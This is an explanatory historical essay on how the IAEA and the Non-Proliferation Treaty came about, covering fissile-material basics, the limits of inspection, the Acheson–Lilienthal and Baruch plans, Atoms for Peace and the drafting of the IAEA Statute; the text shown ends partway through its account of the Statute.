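# The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, what states paid for them, and what carries over to AI

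## Nuclear weapons, nuclear fuel and the problem of control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, set up in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, seals, monitoring and inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, made safeguards a duty for most of the states that joined it. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens its nuclear industry to inspectors.

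### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation studies the long-term health of the survivors. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* estimates that within two to four months the bombs had killed 90,000 to 166,000 of the roughly 340,000 to 350,000 people in Hiroshima, and 60,000 to 80,000 of the 250,000 to 270,000 in Nagasaki. *Children of the Atomic Bomb*, from the UCLA Asian American Studies Center, attributes Hiroshima's higher toll to terrain, since Hiroshima lies on a flat river delta while mountain ridges shielded parts of Nagasaki.

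Much lower figures also circulate. Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed?* repeats an estimate by the Japanese authorities, made six months after the attacks, of 78,000 killed in Hiroshima and 27,000 in Nagasaki, with the missing listed separately. For Nagasaki alone, White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) lists thirteen estimates, from about 21,000 dead or missing in a count from late August 1945 to RERF's upper figure of 80,000.

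The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how many people were in the two cities. Staff of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bombs, assumed Nagasaki had 195,000 inhabitants and estimated 39,000 dead, while a city committee in 1950 assumed 240,000 and estimated 73,884. Evacuees had left, commuters came in by day, and both cities held forced labourers whom nobody had counted. The fires destroyed military personnel records, and whole families died with no one left to report them. An official ground survey in Nagasaki began only on 17 September. One of the later studies left out soldiers and every death without a certain cause. For these reasons the early counts are probably too low, but no later work has resolved the differences.

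The Hiroshima bomb contained around 64 kg of uranium, which would fill a container of three to four litres. According to RERF, only about 1 kg of it underwent fission. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

### Two routes to fissile material

Isotopes are atoms of the same element, with the same number of protons in the nucleus but different numbers of neutrons. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons. If enough of these atoms are close together, the new neutrons split more nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The smallest amount of material that can sustain this reaction is the critical mass. A reactor keeps the reaction steady with rods that absorb neutrons. A bomb brings a critical mass together very fast and holds it together for as long as possible before the explosion blows it apart. From here on,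 "fissile material" means plutonium, or uranium rich in uranium-235, that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb.

Neither can be mined in usable form. Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues explain in *PPNN Briefing Book* (2000) that uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and that nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes have the same chemistry, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass, for example by spinning a uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. The most common type of power reactor, the light water reactor, uses uranium enriched to about 3 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent.

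A plant that enriches uranium to 3 per cent for reactor fuel has already done more than half of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in bombs. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 3 per cent, the plant must remove about 767 of the uranium-238 atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it must remove only about 225 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, which changes these numbers but not the conclusion. Operators can do the remaining work by feeding the product through the same kind of machine again.

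The other route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures slow neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemical methods can separate them. In reprocessing, workers behind heavy shielding dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium. There are also civil reasons to do this. Operators can mix the plutonium with uranium and use it as reactor fuel. One British family of gas-cooled reactors uses fuel whose metal casing corrodes in storage ponds, so reprocessing it is a safety measure. And the breeder reactor, which many planners once counted on, makes more plutonium than it consumes, some of it ideal for weapons.

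How useful a power reactor is to a bomb programme depends on its type and how operators run it. Bailey and colleagues describe light water reactors as a costly and inefficient source of plutonium-239. Heavy water reactors are a good source, and they burn natural uranium, so their owners need no enrichment plant. The United States ran some without turbines, purely to make plutonium for weapons. Much of the difference between civil and military use lies in how often operators replace the fuel. They leave it in for a long time to generate electricity cheaply, and replace it more often to obtain plutonium-239.

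Kile and Kristensen, in a survey of the world's nuclear forces for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce fissile material. Some could do so much more easily than others. A state with a few light water reactors and no reprocessing plant has plutonium, but it is inside highly radioactive fuel, and the state would first have to build a way to extract it. Still, peaceful and military plants rely on the same physics.

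### Why control fell on material

In August 1946 the US Congress banned all exchange of nuclear information with other states. Three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb, with help from spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the American bombs. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War until 1945, had warned that nuclear knowledge belongs to nature and that trying to hide it would only drive the Soviet Union to work in secret, according to the historian Nic Lewis, whom Summerscales interviewed for *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026).

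Some of that knowledge is not difficult. In the simplest design, an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a tube into another. Bailey and colleagues call this method conceptually simple, though it wastes most of the uranium and does not work with plutonium. Plutonium needs a precisely shaped explosion to squeeze it from all sides.

Nuclear material is easier to control than knowledge. A spy can copy a drawing without its owner noticing, but a kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place at a time. Instruments can detect its radiation, a scale can weigh it, and making it takes large, expensive plants, of which the world has few. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales also cites, makes the strongest version of this point when he argues that without raw uranium, no amount of knowledge yields a bomb.

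Governments still use secrecy to delay the spread of nuclear weapons. They classify weapon designs and restrict the sale of enrichment technology. But every scheme of international control since 1946 has focused on material, as Summerscales notes. The stage at which control begins has changed. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international ownership, covered the mines because officials then believed uranium ore was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found too much ore for control to begin there, so it had to begin with the plants and their products.

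### What an inspector can and cannot establish

Inspection starts from a declaration, a state's own account of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's records, then check it against the material itself by counting fuel rods, weighing containers, taking samples for laboratory analysis and measuring radiation. Seals on stores and cameras in halls monitor the material in the months between visits. These checks are meant to detect diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use.

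It works best where the material comes in countable pieces. In a plant that handles the material as liquid or powder, each measurement has some error, and the same percentage error means more kilograms as more material passes through. One per cent of a tonne of plutonium is 10 kg, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. A small shortfall in the records may therefore be a theft or just measurement error.

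A state's declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares one store with 100 kg of plutonium, and an inspector finds 100 kg there. If the state also runs a secret plant elsewhere, its declaration is correct but badly incomplete, and weighing the plutonium at the store won't reveal the plant. To test completeness, an inspector has to look in places where the state says there is nothing to find, which requires other powers and sources of information.

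Bailey and colleagues made one of the more confident claims for safeguards in 2000, when they judged that experience had shown secret diversion of significant amounts from inspected plants to be "very difficult, if not impossible". They wrote for a programme whose declared purpose was to support the NPT, but their judgement is reasonable. It covers only inspected plants, so it concerns the correctness of states' declarations.

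Inspection has two further limits, even when a state's declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors can establish where plutonium is, but not what a government intends to do with it later. They also can only report what they find. If a state seizes its own stock to build a bomb, other governments have to respond to the report, and they may not.

### Warheads and mutual assured destruction

While diplomats worked on the spread of weapons to new states, the two largest powers built them by the thousand.

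| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1968 | 29,561 | about 9,000 |

The American figures are official. Those for 1946 and 1957 come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), and those for 1962 and 1968 from a Pentagon fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet figures are much less certain. Russia has disclosed very little about its stockpile, as Kristensen and Norris point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013), and outsiders' estimates often disagree. The Soviet figures here follow CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table that states no source and gives higher American figures than the official count. It lists 6,129 Soviet weapons in 1965, with the total then rising by 900 to 1,000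 a year, and the 1968 figure is extrapolated at that rate. The broad picture does not depend on these details. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at six to ten years.

Counting warheads also understates the change. The American stockpile's total explosive force grew from 0.18 megatons in 1946 to about 17,500 megatons in 1957. A megaton equals the force of a million tons of TNT. The number of weapons rose about 600-fold in that time, while their combined force rose nearly 100,000-fold, largely because of the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to trigger a far larger reaction.

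Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being struck first. The two sides don't need equal numbers of weapons, but each needs enough that would survive the attack, in submarines at sea or missiles in hardened silos, and reach their targets. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, this condition was at best partly met. Norris, in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), describes only the American forces of the time as mature, and considers it lucky that the crisis did not come later. He also thinks the totals had little to do with calculations of what deterrence required. A US Army general told Congress in the mid-1950s that the Army alone required 151,000 weapons. Full mutual assured destruction came in the later 1960s, as the NPT was taking shape, but this timing does not establish whether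 fear caused the treaty.

### What states could be asked to give up

Governments that accepted control over their nuclear industries, or considered it and refused, weighed five kinds of burden, of which only the financial one can be added up.

- Money and staff. Someone has to pay for inspectors, instruments and laboratories, and plant operators spend working hours on records and visits.
- Access to sites. Foreign officials enter plants that a government would otherwise close to them, some of them near military installations.
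- Commercial secrets. An inspector who walks through an enrichment plant may learn how it works, and may come from a country whose firms compete for the same customers.
- Forgone weapon options. A state that renounces the bomb gives up a means of defence that a rival may have or may later get, and comes to rely on the promises of allies.
- Unequal status. Some states keep the bomb and are exempt from inspections that others must accept. The nuclear-weapon states later volunteered some civil plants for inspection in the name of what Bailey and colleagues call "equality of misery", but an offer of that kind is still a choice, and for everyone else inspection is a duty.

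Most of the dates below are in Bailey and colleagues, and the years of the first tests in Kile and Kristensen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan at the United Nations |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 1952 | The United Kingdom tests its first bomb |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech |
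| July 1957 | The IAEA comes into being |
| January 1958 | The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has its own inspectors, starts work |
| 1960 | France tests its first bomb |
| 1961 | The IAEA adopts its first inspection rules |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1964 | China tests its first bomb |
| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |
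| 1971 | The IAEA agrees the model for inspections under the NPT |
| 1974 | India, outside the NPT, explodes a nuclear device |
| 1975 | West Germany ratifies the NPT |
| 1976 | Japan ratifies the NPT |

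## The plan for international ownership, 1945 to 1949

Proposals for international control are older than the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin D. Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and to open talks on control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the efforts at control from this point, looking for lessons that may apply to newer technologies such as AI. Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt, they write, asked for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. Bohr did not explain who would verify anything, in what order states would act, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. He persuaded neither leader. Churchill thought Bohr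 had come close to committing a crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr believed he had made an impression.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, told Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science with everyone, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and let an international organisation send inspectors. From November 1945 Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's rich uranium ore, and claimed that December that the buyers controlled 97 per cent of world output. Secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and others from contesting his forecast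 properly. The forecast mattered because a government has much less reason to bargain if it expects to be the only one with the bomb for twenty years rather than four.

The bombing of Hiroshima made the subject public, and scientists who had built the bomb began to campaign. In the last three months of 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington and gave interviews, radio talks and speeches. They spent much of their effort refuting the popular idea that the bomb depended on a single secret. Opinion polls were only partly encouraging. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret, though 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build a bomb anyway. In October only 17 per cent favoured control through the United Nations Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the powers to agree never to use the bomb in war.

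President Harry Truman and the Prime Ministers of Britain and Canada committed to international control of atomic energy on 15 November 1945. That month Bush drew up a plan in three stages. States would first share basic science. They would then admit inspectors while gradually exchanging information about materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created a month later. The American government now needed a proposal to put to the commission.

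### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, gave the task to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, taught the others the physics and drafted most of the text. The other three were company executives. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

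The consultants first looked for a good inspection system. They examined an arrangement in which states would keep their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, admit inspectors, and promise not to build bombs. They concluded unanimously that this arrangement could not provide security.

Part of their reasoning was technical. An inspector in an enrichment plant sees the same machines whether the owner intends to make reactor fuel or bombs. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. People who only checked other people's plants would soon fall behind.

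The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. One plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Besides reading meters and accounts, they would have to question employees of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would see industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Able engineers would not want a job that consisted of looking for evidence of bad faith. Each visit would also show the host country that others doubted its word.

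Rivalry between states underlay all this. As long as each state owned plants that it could convert to making bombs, each would have grounds to suspect the others of cheating, and so a motive to cheat first. The consultants thought no inspection system, however ingenious, could withstand that pressure. They still wanted inspection, but only after other measures had made the job manageable.

### An authority that owns the mines

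Barnard and colleagues proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a violation as soon as it opened, whatever its purpose. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what became of the ore. The same reasoning applied to plutonium reactors and enrichment plants. The consultants wanted clear danger signals that came early enough for other states to act.

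This required a line between dangerous and safe activities. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making that into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were all classed as dangerous. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on them. It would survey the world for uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into another bomb material, and own or lease the deposits. It would also build and run the production plants. Its staff would study atomic explosives so that no government could get ahead of them.

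States and companies could carry on the safe activities under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and power reactors fuelled with material leased from the Authority. The Authority's engineers would inspect the licensed reactors while visiting to give advice. If they suspected a hidden plant somewhere they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to the International Court and ask it to request access. The licensed power reactors would depend on the dangerous activities for their fuel, so the Authority's own reactors would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the licensed ones produced. About half of all atomic power would therefore belong to an international monopoly.

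The line also depended on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" its fuel by adding another isotope, which would leave it useful in a reactor but useless in a bomb. They admitted that a state could remove the additive with a large effort, and that later discoveries might move the line. Other readers doubted the idea as soon as the government published the report on 28 March. According to the Department of State's press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves called leading project scientists together to examine how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing was a speculative fix that later experience has not supported. Without it, many of the licensed power reactors would have counted as dangerous, leaving a smaller share to states and private firms.

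A state might also seize nuclear plants or fuel on its territory. The consultants gave a warning time for one case, the seizure of denatured fuel from a licensed power reactor. The government would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel, remove the additive and build a weapons plant, and might need two or three years to make a few bombs. That estimate depended on denaturing being effective. A government that seized one of the Authority's production plants would have fewer steps left, and the consultants did not think United Nations guards could hold a plant against the country around it. The Authority would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could take over similar ones on theirs. For the United States, this meant accepting that facilities like its own at Oak Ridge and Hanford would one day be built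 in other countries, presumably including the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused merely to present other people's work. The plan he put before the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but differed from the consultants' report in several ways.

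Baruch added immediate and certain punishment, which could include atomic attack and which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also asked for a survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones, as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only once control was working. Accounts differ on who would have owned the mines. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry under the Authority's licence or inspection, partly to protect business, whereas Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, writes that the Authority would have owned the mines under Baruch's plan too. In both accounts, uranium would have come under international supervision from the mine onward.

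Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months of its entry into force. One committee would then organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto.

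| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns and runs everything dangerous | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants and supervises the rest | No international ownership |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials, on terms still to negotiate | Survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
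| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |
| A violation | A danger signal to which other states can respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | A crime that each state punishes under its own law |

Baruch based most of his public case on removing the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought this was a mistake. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including go to war, and no vote at the United Nations would prevent them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had almost no strategic value. By telling the public that removing it was essential, Baruch made it hard for himself to give up that demand in exchange for concessions.

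### Who gives up what first

The dispute over the order of steps went much deeper. It arose because the two sides had different things to give up.

Under Gromyko's plan the United States would have disarmed first. If it had destroyed its bombs within three months while the Soviet Union secretly continued its own project, no inspectors would have been in place to find the project, and the Soviet Union would in time have owned the world's only atomic bombs. The United States had also sent most of its army home, and its officials regarded the bomb as their main answer to the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. They overestimated their stockpile. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the official count for that year is nine. The small stockpile was itself a reason to avoid disclosure, since an honest declaration would have revealed its size to Stalin.

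Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to let foreigners map its uranium and its plants before the United States gave up its bombs. If the United States then found a reason to stop, it would have kept its bombs and gained a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this option to leave early a hidden American veto. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack before the Soviet Union could arm, and one obstacle was that military planners did not know where to aim. Wallace made much the same argument about the plan to Truman in July 1946. In his view, the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

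Smaller steps would have reduced these risks but not removed them. The steps were also hard to match, because one side would be giving up weapons and the other secrecy. Disclosure is irreversible, since a state cannot hide a mine again once foreign geologists have seen it, whereas it can restart a bomb factory it has closed. The Americans faced the same difficulty with their own knowledge. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, Bush and Conant, estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The committee therefore divided disclosure into stages, with the design of the bomb last. It also noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

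Barnard and colleagues had thought the timetable would affect whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it could work once they had. That was true, but governments had to get through the transition before they could benefit from the plan. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda*'s main complaint about Baruch's plan was that the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition.

Inspection raised a related problem. Checks limited enough for Stalin to accept would have left the Americans unsure whether there was a secret Soviet programme, because ruling one out would have meant opening a closed country to people its government regarded as enemies. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments.

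### The vote and the Soviet bomb

By mid-1946 the American government had largely given up on agreement, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating for propaganda. Baruch wanted a vote that would put the blame on Moscow. According to Williams, the commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946 with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote settled nothing, because the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegation to withdraw from the talks.

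Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union paused its weapons programme for the negotiations. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That was close to the time Bush and Conant had allowed, while Groves had forecast twenty years. Most American intelligence officers and military planners had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon, and one American war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

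### Whether a better offer could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that so many causes worked against agreement that removing one or two would not have changed the outcome. Besides the problem of sequence, they point to weak support in both capitals. Many American officials valued the bomb as a defence and a source of diplomatic pressure, and few feared an arms race that they expected to win. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of Soviet spies in February 1946, destroyed what trust remained. In Zaidi and Dafoe's view, clearer and better-informed American policy would probably have failed as well. They think the plan could have succeeded only in a very different history, for example one in which Stalin died in late 1945, or the two powers had similar forces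 and could exchange equivalent concessions.

Some Americans at the time put more of the blame on their own government. Wallace objected to the order of steps and to the fight over the veto. In a January 1948 article quoted by Summerscales, Oppenheimer argued that the government should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level instead of relying on a United Nations forum with little diplomatic power. He also saw a contradiction in advocating openness while keeping secrets. Summerscales adds that the Soviet government had shown cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report before it rejected Baruch's version.

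These critics were right that Baruch could have made a better offer. He could have dropped the veto clause with almost no harm to American security, and he could have offered some early American step, such as a halt in bomb production, in return for the survey of Soviet ore. He had little wish to try. Williams quotes his reason for holding out: "we've got it and they haven't". So nobody made Stalin the best American offer, and we can only infer how he would have answered it.

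Zaidi and Dafoe still have the stronger case. A fairer timetable would have changed when the Soviet Union had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project, but it would still have had to do both, and the evidence suggests that Stalin would do neither. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is one official's late recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American. But Stalin's successors also resisted intrusive inspection for decades, under quite different American offers, and Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer". A better offer would have tested Stalin's willingness to agree, and refusing it might have lost the Soviet Union some sympathy abroad. It would have led to an agreement only if he had accepted terms he was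 refusing elsewhere.

The two governments refused different concessions. The United States would not give up its weapons before control was in place, or rely on a Soviet promise in the meantime. On paper it accepted more than any state has since, including international ownership of its most important nuclear plants, but only at the end of a process that it could leave early. The Soviet Union refused to allow access to its territory or to give up a weapon that its rival already had. It also objected to unequal status, because the United States would have been the only nuclear power throughout the transition and the United Nations had a majority friendly to Washington. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

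Commercial interests mattered less, though they help to explain why Baruch wanted private firms in the mines. Money hardly entered the dispute, because the negotiations never got as far as how to compensate mine owners or divide the Authority's costs among its members, which the consultants had left open. The agency that governments founded in 1957 was much weaker than the proposed Authority, and joining it did not require either power to give up its bombs or hand over its mines.

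## The founding of the IAEA and its first inspections, 1953 to 1968

In 1953 the American government wanted to create a common pool of uranium that would shrink both superpowers' stocks of bomb material. Over the next four years it settled for a less ambitious plan, an agency that would promote nuclear technology and inspect what it helped to supply. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. It owned no mines and ran no reactors, and the only legal duty of a state that joined was to pay its share of the costs. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), by David Fischer, describes this retreat in detail. Fischer helped to negotiate the Statute, the Agency's founding charter, and worked in its secretariat until 1981. The Agency published his book, though he writes bluntly about its failures.

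### Eisenhower's pool

In April 1952 Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked a panel under Robert Oppenheimer for advice on nuclear policy. The panel warned in its January 1953 report that the Soviet Union might soon have enough bombs and bombers to destroy 100 urban industrial targets, and with them the American industrial base. The United States could do little about this except threaten to retaliate.

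The panel's advice was much more modest than the plans of 1946. It urged the President to publish American output of fissile material and estimates of Soviet strength, so that neither side would misjudge the other and strike first. It also wanted the two powers to limit their arsenals and bomber fleets until neither had to fear a sudden, decisive attack. American officials had stopped expecting the abolition of nuclear weapons because, as Fischer explains, it now seemed too late to verify that neither side had a secret stock of them or of fissile material.

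Dwight Eisenhower became President in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. In August the Soviet Union tested what Americans took to be a hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower's speechwriter turned the panel's advice into drafts, but they described only the prospect of atomic catastrophe. Eisenhower recalls in his memoirs, in a passage the IAEA reprinted, that he had an idea of his own, which an aide passed on to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give "X kilograms" of fissile material to the United Nations for peaceful use. Strauss suggested storing the uranium diluted and in solution, which would make it hard to steal.

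On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower presented the idea to the United Nations General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Governments would give natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard this material and allot it to peaceful projects, especially generating electricity in countries short of power. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could then use the material they had given in bombs. If both kept contributing, their stocks might in time fall below the level at which either could hope to win by striking first.

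The pool avoided the quarrel over who should go first, which had defeated the Baruch Plan, because both powers would give up small amounts of the same material. A state could deliver a weighed container of uranium without letting foreigners see what it had kept. Eisenhower said the proposal's great virtue was that work could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

But the pool did not limit how much new material a donor could make at home. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower's plan included a later freeze on production, which the agency would monitor. A freeze would have required inspectors inside the production plants of both powers, and the pool was attractive because it did not require them.

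The speech also had a more immediate purpose. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft for American officials, credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons.

### The Soviet objection and the Bravo test

The American and Soviet governments began talks in January 1954. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet Foreign Minister, wanted the powers to renounce the use of nuclear weapons. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, refused because he regarded these weapons as the West's strongest defence against attack.

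On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was about 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had predicted. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The test caused worldwide alarm about fallout, and India called for an end to all nuclear explosions. Fischer writes that the United States tried to deflect that call by proposing a United Nations committee to study the effects of radiation on health. The committee began in 1956, separate from the planned agency, because Western governments held that the agency should not deal with fallout from military tests. The IAEA was therefore founded with no responsibility for that fallout.

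Eighteen days after the Bravo test, Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the agency. Molotov replied on 27 April with two technical objections. He argued that the material states were likely to contribute would hardly reduce the amount going into weapons. He also argued that reactors that generate electricity also make bomb material, so an agency that spread reactors would increase the world's supply of it.

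The second objection was correct, and it surprised Dulles. Gerard Smith, an American official who later negotiated arms agreements with the Soviet Union, recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. Smith wrote that when the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop this material from spreading, the best available answer was that "ways could be found". The official American note of 1 May said much the same. Eisenhower's speech had not explicitly mentioned safeguards. They became necessary once American officials had to answer Molotov, because a pool that supplied reactor fuel needed a way to show where the plutonium went.

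Dulles also told the Soviet government that the United States would go ahead without it. A pool without Soviet uranium would have drawn down only Western stocks, so in November 1954 the American delegate to the United Nations said it might be better for the agency to act as a clearing house. The agency would match states that wanted uranium with states that had some, and keep none itself.

According to the State Department history, the Soviet position then changed in steps. In November 1954 Moscow stopped insisting on a ban on nuclear weapons as a condition for talks on peaceful uses. In July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kg of fissile material. That August, scientists from six countries met in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American team, reported that the Soviet side neither denied that inspection could work nor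 showed enthusiasm for it. By 1 October the Soviet government was asking for an agency that held material itself and employed its own inspectors, provided that the inspectors respected the sovereignty of the states they visited. American officials called the change apparently radical and thought the Geneva talks might have contributed to it.

### Who wrote the Statute

The United States first drafted the Statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five had places because they produced uranium, which still seemed scarce. American officials knew the group would look unrepresentative, with no members from Latin America and only Australia and South Africa from all of Asia, Africa and the Pacific. But they wanted to work fast, and expected others to join once the agency existed. After many governments objected in the General Assembly in late 1955,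 the group admitted the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and promised a conference at which every prospective member could amend the text.

The twelve governments agreed on a draft between February and April 1956. The conference opened in New York on 20 September with 82 states, under rules that required a two-thirds majority for any amendment. It approved the Statute on 23 October, and the Agency was established the following July. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American diplomat who took part, wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the talks' most significant feature was that they succeeded at all. They succeeded partly because the Statute required little of new members.

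Three of its articles determined what the Agency could do and who would pay.

| Article | What it provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| III, functions | The Agency may supply material, equipment and services. It may apply safeguards to its own projects, to a deal between states if the parties ask, and to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. | No state has to ask for anything. |
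| XII, safeguards | The Agency may approve plant designs, require records and reports, approve the method of reprocessing, demand that states deposit surplus plutonium, and send inspectors with access at all times to all relevant places, data and people. | These rights apply only as far as they are relevant to the project or arrangement in question. |
| XIV, finance | All members pay compulsory shares of the administrative costs, which include inspection. Recipients pay for the material and services they receive. Gifts and profits go into a separate fund. | Budgets need a two-thirds majority. |

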